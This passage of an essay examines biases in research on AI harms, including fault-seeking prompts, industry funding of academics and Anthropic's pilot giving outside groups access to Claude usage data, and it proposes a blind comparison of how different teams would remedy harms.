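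Researchers can also find too much harm because they are looking for it. *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how this can happen with Anthropic Insights, the company's research tool, which has Claude answer the same questions about every conversation in a sample. If a question asks for a fault and doesn't allow "none" as an answer, Claude will name one, however minor. The tool's prompts also encourage Claude to describe harm clearly, so it may label ordinary agreement with a user "uncritical sycophancy".

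This warning benefits Anthropic, but it seems sound, and company and independent studies both have a similar problem. For example, Sharma's and Cheng's teams both used test cases that were likely to expose bad answers. Such tests can show that a failure occurs and whether a new model fails less often, but not how often ordinary users encounter it.

Academics' dependence on companies may bias their work in the opposite direction. Li's and Moore's teams both had some support from AI developers. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 articles in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. In 49% of them, at least one author had recent ties to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft through funding, joint research or employment. Readers could have identified a link to industry from only 20% of the articles.

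Industry ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and rare in research on how platforms behave. This pattern could arise if industry money drew attention towards users, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that companies may simply support scientists who already study users. They also disclose that two of them belong to a research centre that has received funding from Microsoft.

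*Brainrot* (May 2026) suggests that something similar has happened in AI. It argues that universities have followed the industry's research interests because the industry has the money, computing power and talent. It also says companies are likely to prioritize risks that regulation already covers, such as hate speech. However, it acknowledges that its list of causes depends heavily on its authors' perception. If the paper is right, company and independent authors may agree about model changes partly because they work under the same influences.

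### Outside researchers and Claude's usage data

One way to separate these explanations is to give company and independent authors the same evidence. Anthropic took a step towards this with a pilot programme, described in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*. Three groups took part: the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each chose its own research questions and received results from about 250,000 conversations held in April and May 2026.

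Anthropic helped the groups word their questions for its tool and checked their proposals for legal risk. The contracts limited the company's review to users' privacy, information that could help people break its rules, its confidential information, and accuracy. The researchers were otherwise free to publish findings that embarrassed the company.

The groups were still not fully independent of Anthropic, which chose groups it already knew, paid for the runs and had the final say on what data to share. Anthropic says it altered or removed 1.8% to 3.3% of the descriptions it reviewed for each group, covering about 3% to 4% of conversations. It also withheld all of Oxford's results for one question because it suspected that the wording had misled Claude.

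Anthropic shared most descriptions of misuse but withheld those that explained how users had got around its safeguards. This precaution is sensible because other people could copy a working method. But the withheld descriptions would be among the most useful evidence for deciding where to place a remedy, since they might show whether the model or a filter had failed.

Protecting privacy may be less of an obstacle. Anthropic gave specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the data it planned to release, and they could not identify anyone.

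Anthropic has released the aggregate data from all three projects, none of which is mainly about misuse. The Stanford group's paper, *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), reports that 56% of the conversations it could assess involved consequential tasks, meaning work that affects other people or is hard to undo. People led the work in 72% of conversations. Oxford's early results link Claude's refusals and disagreement to users who push back. METR's early results suggest that newer models save people more time. Anthropic lists the Oxford and METR papers as unfinished.

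METR's project comes closest to a comparison between company and outside authors. Anthropic's economists had studied about 400,000 sessions with its coding tool in *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), and METR looked at sessions with the same tool. But the samples differ, and both studies are about work rather than harm. Anthropic also put the two teams in touch. It says this improved both studies, but the contact makes any agreement between their findings less informative.

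A better test would give the same sample of harmful conversations to Anthropic's investigators, the people who train its models and an outside team. Each group would propose remedies without consulting the others, and someone who didn't know which group had written which list would then sort the remedies. If all three lists were similar, the differences between published documents would probably come from evidence or from review before publication. If the investigators and the trainers disagreed, their different jobs would be the more likely reason. If they agreed with each other but not with the outside team, commercial interest would look more important. The outside team would need the descriptions of failed safeguards and some information about Claude's training, neither of which the pilot provided.
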